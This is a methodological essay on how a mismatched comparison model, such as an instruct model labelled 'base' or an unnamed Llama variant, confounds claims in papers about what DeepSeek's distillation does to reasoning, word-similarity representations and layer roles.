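A reader can often use the paper and DeepSeek's list of starting checkpoints to work out how much of the conclusion depends on the choice of comparison model, without rerunning the experiments or training a control model, which most readers can't do. Five checks are enough for most papers.

1. Find the exact name of each model, preferably the repository it came from. A label such as "base" or "original" is not enough.
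2. Look up the distilled model's starting checkpoint in the developer's own paper, and list the training that separates it from the comparator.
3. Find the verb in the main claim. "Has" and "differs from" describe two released models. "Gains", "loses" and "reshapes" describe a change, which requires a measurement from before the training.
4. Check that both models took the same test, with the same questions, prompt format and tokens and the same rule for reading off the answer.
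5. See whether the paper tried a second comparator, and whether the result held.

A paper that fails one of these checks may still support a useful conclusion, though often a narrower one than its abstract suggests.

### Instruct models labelled "base"

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, asked whether a model's written reasoning shows when the model settled on its answer. They had nine models solve problems from seven benchmarks and divided each solution into steps. At each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations, and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also recorded whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Their agreement score is the share of steps at which the two measures match.

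Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model commits at step 2 but doesn't write the answer until step 8. The signs match at step 1, when both are absent, and at steps 8 to 10, when both are present, so the score is 0.4. The average over all models and benchmarks was 0.619.

Li and colleagues compared three distilled models with Qwen2.5 models of the same size, which they call architecture controls, to find out what DeepSeek's training does to this score. Their list of models gives the controls as Qwen2.5-Instruct at 7B, 14B and 32B, but one figure and one appendix label them "base". A reader who sees only those parts would take this for a before-and-after comparison.

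The last column of the table is the average difference after leaving out the benchmark with the largest difference at that size.

| Size | Instruct | Distilled | Difference | Without the largest benchmark difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.724 | 0.719 | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| 14B | 0.501 | 0.557 | +0.056 | +0.001 |
| 32B | 0.663 | 0.557 | −0.106 | −0.012 |

Li and colleagues describe the pattern as scale-dependent, though they warn against reading it as a simple scaling law. But the 7B pair differs from the other two in more than size, because only the 7B distilled model started from a math model, which had extra pretraining and a lower RoPE base. The near-zero result at 7B could mean that distillation has little effect on small models, or that its effect and the effect of starting from a math model cancelled out.

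The 14B and 32B pairs have the same kind of lineage, so comparing them avoids this problem. However, the two distilled models have the same average score, 0.557, so the whole change from +0.056 to −0.106 comes from the instruct models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the instruct models score 0.895 at 7B, 0.193 at 14B and 0.897 at 32B. A property of reasoning seems unlikely to nearly vanish at 14B and return at 32B. The score presumably depends on something more superficial, such as how early a model mentions the right option.

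The paper's other claim about training is about the types of mismatch. A "confabulated step" is a mismatched step at which the probability of the answer barely changes, usually because the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. A "contradictory state" is a confident disagreement between the internal signal and the text. At 32B, confabulated steps make up 57.6 percent of detected mismatches in the instruct model and 37.4 percent in the distilled one. Contradictory states make up 7.1 percent in the instruct model and 28.9 percent in the distilled one.

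The distilled model has almost as many confabulated steps as the instruct model (9,674 against 10,096). Their share is smaller mainly because the distilled model has six times as many contradictory states. According to the abstract, confabulated steps decrease and contradictory states increase, but nobody measured Qwen2.5-32B, the parent of both models, so Qwen's instruction tuning could equally have caused the difference.

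The difference in the mix of mismatches also grows with model size. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1, it is 0.058 at 7B, 0.155 at 14B and 0.289 at 32B. The increase from 7B to 14B coincides with the change of lineage, so mathematics pretraining could explain it. Lineage doesn't change between 14B and 32B, so that increase is better evidence that size matters, although it rests on only two pairs of models.

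Each model also wrote its own solutions, so the scores are based on comparing activations on different texts of different lengths. None of the nine models is the checkpoint that a distilled one was trained from.

The paper's main finding still holds because it doesn't depend on the comparison. Written reasoning often doesn't match the model's internal state, and much of the text after the model has settled on an answer seems unnecessary for producing it. When Li and colleagues cut solutions off at a confabulated step, accuracy was 0.078 higher than when they cut at a random step. The 32B difference in mismatch types is also still valid as a description of two released models, though the paper doesn't show that DeepSeek's training caused it.

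### A gap that mostly came from the comparator

Researchers often test whether a model uses written reasoning by putting errors into some steps and measuring how far accuracy falls. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, objects that worked solutions usually end by stating the answer, and a model may simply copy that line. To test this, Garcia took correct solutions to grade-school word problems, replaced the final answer with a wrong one, and counted how often each model repeated the wrong answer.

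On GSM8K-v1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated the wrong answer at a rate of 0.980, Qwen2.5-7B at 0.900, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 0.590.

The paper's main table of these results is easier to misread. It lists the instruct model at 1.00 and the distilled model at 0.98, but the 1.00 comes from a second version with a more forceful wrong ending, and the 0.98 comes from the first. A reader who compared the two rows would conclude that the models behave alike.

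On the matching version, the distilled model's rate is 0.39 higher than the instruct model's, which looks like a serious side effect of reasoning training. The general base model shows where most of the gap comes from:

0.98 − 0.59 = (0.98 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.59)

0.39 = 0.08 + 0.31

The 0.31 comes from Qwen's instruction tuning, which made the comparator much less likely to copy a wrong answer. Mathematics pretraining and distillation together account for only 0.08.

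Working out how much of the 0.08 difference comes from distillation would require a score for the distilled model's parent. Garcia correctly describes the distilled model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is not among the ten models listed in the paper. Distillation raised the rate by 0.18 if the parent would have scored 0.80, but lowered it by 0.02 if the parent would have scored 1.00.

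No parent could score above 1.00, so distillation can't have lowered the measured rate by more than 0.02. Garcia tested the distilled model on only 100 problems, and chance alone could put its true rate as low as about 0.93, so a cautious limit on the drop is 0.07. Garcia asked whether distillation might teach a model to resist a wrong stated answer and saw no sign of it in this one model. That conclusion holds on this test without a measurement of the parent, but a claim that distillation made the model worse would need one.

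In this kind of test, the measured rate can depend heavily on the rule for extracting answers. In the version with the stronger ending, Garcia reports a rate of 0.30 under a strict rule and 1.00 after correcting for stray minus signs. Anyone relying on the 0.39 gap should confirm that Garcia applied the same rule to all three models.

The comparison also has a limitation unrelated to lineage. Garcia limited responses to 640 tokens, and the models apparently had to answer almost at once. Given only the question, the distilled model solved 1 percent of these grade-school problems, although it does far better when it can reason at length. The experiment therefore tests how the distilled model reads a finished solution without first working through the problem. With room to do that, it might detect that the last line is wrong.

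### A paper that names its own confound

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, studied whether language models judge word similarity as people do. They used 2,539 sets of three words, and in each set people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. For "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", while all the pretrained models chose "rat".

Linhardt and colleagues gave the model each word separately and took its choice to be the candidate whose activation had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor word's. The score is the share of sets on which this choice matched the human majority, at the layer where the model did best. They report results for DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models in an appendix.

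| Size | General base | Instruct | Distilled | Distilled − instruct | Distilled − general base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.64 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.71 | −0.08 | +0.05 |

Linhardt and colleagues call the two distilled scores comparably low. They are low compared with the instruct models' scores, but the 7B distilled model scores higher than the general base. With this many word sets, chance would move each score by only about 0.01, so the change of sign is probably real.

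Linhardt and colleagues speculate that a reasoning model may not need activations that encode similarity so directly, since it can work out the answer in writing. The 7B model's written answers fit this idea, matching the human choice 80 percent of the time, against 79 percent for the instruct model. But the researchers also note that, in these two models, reasoning is confounded with the parent's mathematical training.

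This is the right caution, and few papers include it. Without a score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect of distillation could go either way.

The input format is another confound, besides the mathematical parent. Linhardt and colleagues gave pretrained models the bare words and instruct models the same words inside a chat template. They don't state which format the distilled models received. The format may matter a lot for Qwen. At all four sizes they tested, the Qwen base models scored 0.66 or 0.67 and the instruct models between 0.78 and 0.80. Qwen2.5 adds no start marker by default, so a bare word comes first in the model's input, and language models often produce unusual activations for the first token. Llama models do add a start marker, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.81 before instruction tuning and 0.82 after. Some of the Qwen instruct models' advantage could therefore come from the template.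 Running the Qwen base models on words inside the same template would show how much.

The table is still useful as a description, provided the reader remembers that the formats may differ. Testing both mathematical parents in the format that the distilled models received would be enough to isolate the effect of distillation. The experiment would be small, since the models only have to process single words.

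### A comparator without a full name

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* reports removing layers from "LLaMA-3.1-8B" and from DeepSeek's distilled version. The two models are mismatched if the first was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not if it was Meta's pretrained model.

The paper's wording suggests that the comparison used the pretrained model. It calls the model "base" and "original", never "Instruct", and Meta uses the name without that suffix for the pretrained version. But Li and colleagues also used "base" for models that were plainly instruct versions, so that word alone is weak evidence.

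One result suggests that the Llama was the instruct version. If both models lost 0.6 or more in accuracy on the grade-school word problems, as the paper reports, the unpruned Llama must have solved at least 60 percent of them. Published scores for the pretrained 8B model on this test are usually somewhat lower, while the instruct version scores well above 60 percent. The reported loss may apply only to the worse-affected model, or the prompt may have been unusually helpful. The pretrained model is still the more natural reading of the paper, but the paper doesn't give the repository name that would confirm it or rule it out.

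The answer matters most for the experiments in which the researchers swapped output projections between the same layers of the two models. An output projection is the matrix that combines the results of a layer's attention heads. Putting Llama's matrices into the distilled model, one layer at a time, lowered accuracy by up to 0.06 in the early and middle layers and had little effect in later ones. Putting the distilled model's matrices into Llama raised accuracy slightly in the middle layers.

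If the Llama was the pretrained model, each swap into the distilled model undoes what distillation did to one matrix. If it was the instruct version, the swap also adds changes from Meta's tuning, which the rest of the distilled network was never trained with. The 0.06 drop in accuracy could then come from a mismatch between the swapped matrix and the rest of the network. A mismatch is a concern even with the pretrained model, since distillation changed the surrounding matrices too. A useful control would be to change the matrix by the same amount in a random direction and see whether accuracy falls as far.

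The researchers also replaced the distilled model's layers with Llama's cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy fell by up to 0.4 after the first few replacements, then gradually approached Llama's as they replaced more. They conclude that the early and middle layers are crucial for transferring what the model learned through distillation. But if they exchanged whole layers, the hybrid eventually becomes almost entirely Llama, so its accuracy has to approach Llama's. The early drop might come from joining two networks rather than from the importance of those particular layers. Starting the replacement from the last layer would help distinguish these explanations.

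The results for the distilled model alone hold whichever Llama it was compared with. For example, removing a single attention head reduces performance by at most about 0.03 at layer 12, 0.015 at layer 18 and 0.008 at layer 30. The claim that distillation redistributes reasoning across the layers does depend on which Llama was used. Even if that Llama was the right parent, the evidence for the claim is modest, because the distilled model was only slightly more robust in the deeper layers.

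### When a mismatch does little harm

A mismatch can't affect a claim about the distilled model alone. Garcia also gave DeepSeek's 7B model worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. Putting errors into the last third of each solution reduced the model's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.06. When Garcia removed the stated answer from the solutions, the same kind of errors reduced accuracy only from 0.54 to 0.51. Both results come from the same weights, so the difference shows that this model relies heavily on the stated answer, whatever its parent was.

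Lineage also matters little to someone choosing between two released models. Suppose a company wants a 7B model to check worked solutions written by students. On Garcia's test, the instruct model is less likely to accept a wrong final answer, and the company can act on that without knowing whether Qwen's tuning is the reason. But it needs a fair test of both models as it would use them, which here means letting the distilled model reason before answering.

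Sometimes only one stage of training could plausibly have caused a difference. For example, the 7B model tends to introduce itself as DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen team finished its instruct model before DeepSeek-R1 existed, and training on a trillion tokens of mathematics would not teach a model that name. Researchers could compare the 7B model with any Qwen model and correctly attribute this behaviour to distillation, but few internal differences are this distinctive.

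A distilled model's score near the end of the scale can also limit how misleading the comparison is. In Garcia's test, the unmeasured parent could have scored only slightly higher than the distilled model. Similarly, if a distilled model scored close to zero on some ability, its parent couldn't have scored much lower, so distillation can't have improved the ability much.

A mismatch does the most harm when a study claims a change, the score is far from either end of its scale, and the comparison model was separately trained in the same ability. Many studies of reasoning features in the 7B model meet all three conditions.

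### Wording a justified claim

A short statement in the methods section prevents most misreadings. For the 7B pair, it could read: "We compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek trained the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which we did not test, so the differences we report may come from mathematics pretraining, distillation or the instruct model's tuning."

The verb in the main claim should then fit the evidence. The table gives an overstated claim and a justified one for each of the four cases. The overstated claims are invented, and some are stronger than the papers' own claims.

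| Evidence | Overstated | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Types of mismatch at 32B | "Distillation replaces confabulated steps with contradictory states." | "The distilled model had six times as many contradictory states as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both descend from Qwen2.5-32B, so the later training of either model could be the cause." |
| Copying a wrong answer at 7B | "Reasoning training makes models copy wrong answers." | "The distilled model copied the wrong answer in 98 of 100 problems. Distillation therefore gave it little or no resistance, and may have made it worse." |
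| Word similarity at 7B | "Reasoning training makes a model's representations less human." | "The distilled model matched human choices less often than the instruct model and more often than the general base. We did not test its parent." |
| Layer removal at 8B | "Distillation spreads reasoning across the network." | "The distilled model lost slightly less accuracy than its parent, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, when we removed deeper layers." |

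The last claim is justified only if the researchers confirm that they used the pretrained Llama. If they used the instruct version, they should name it and drop the word "parent".
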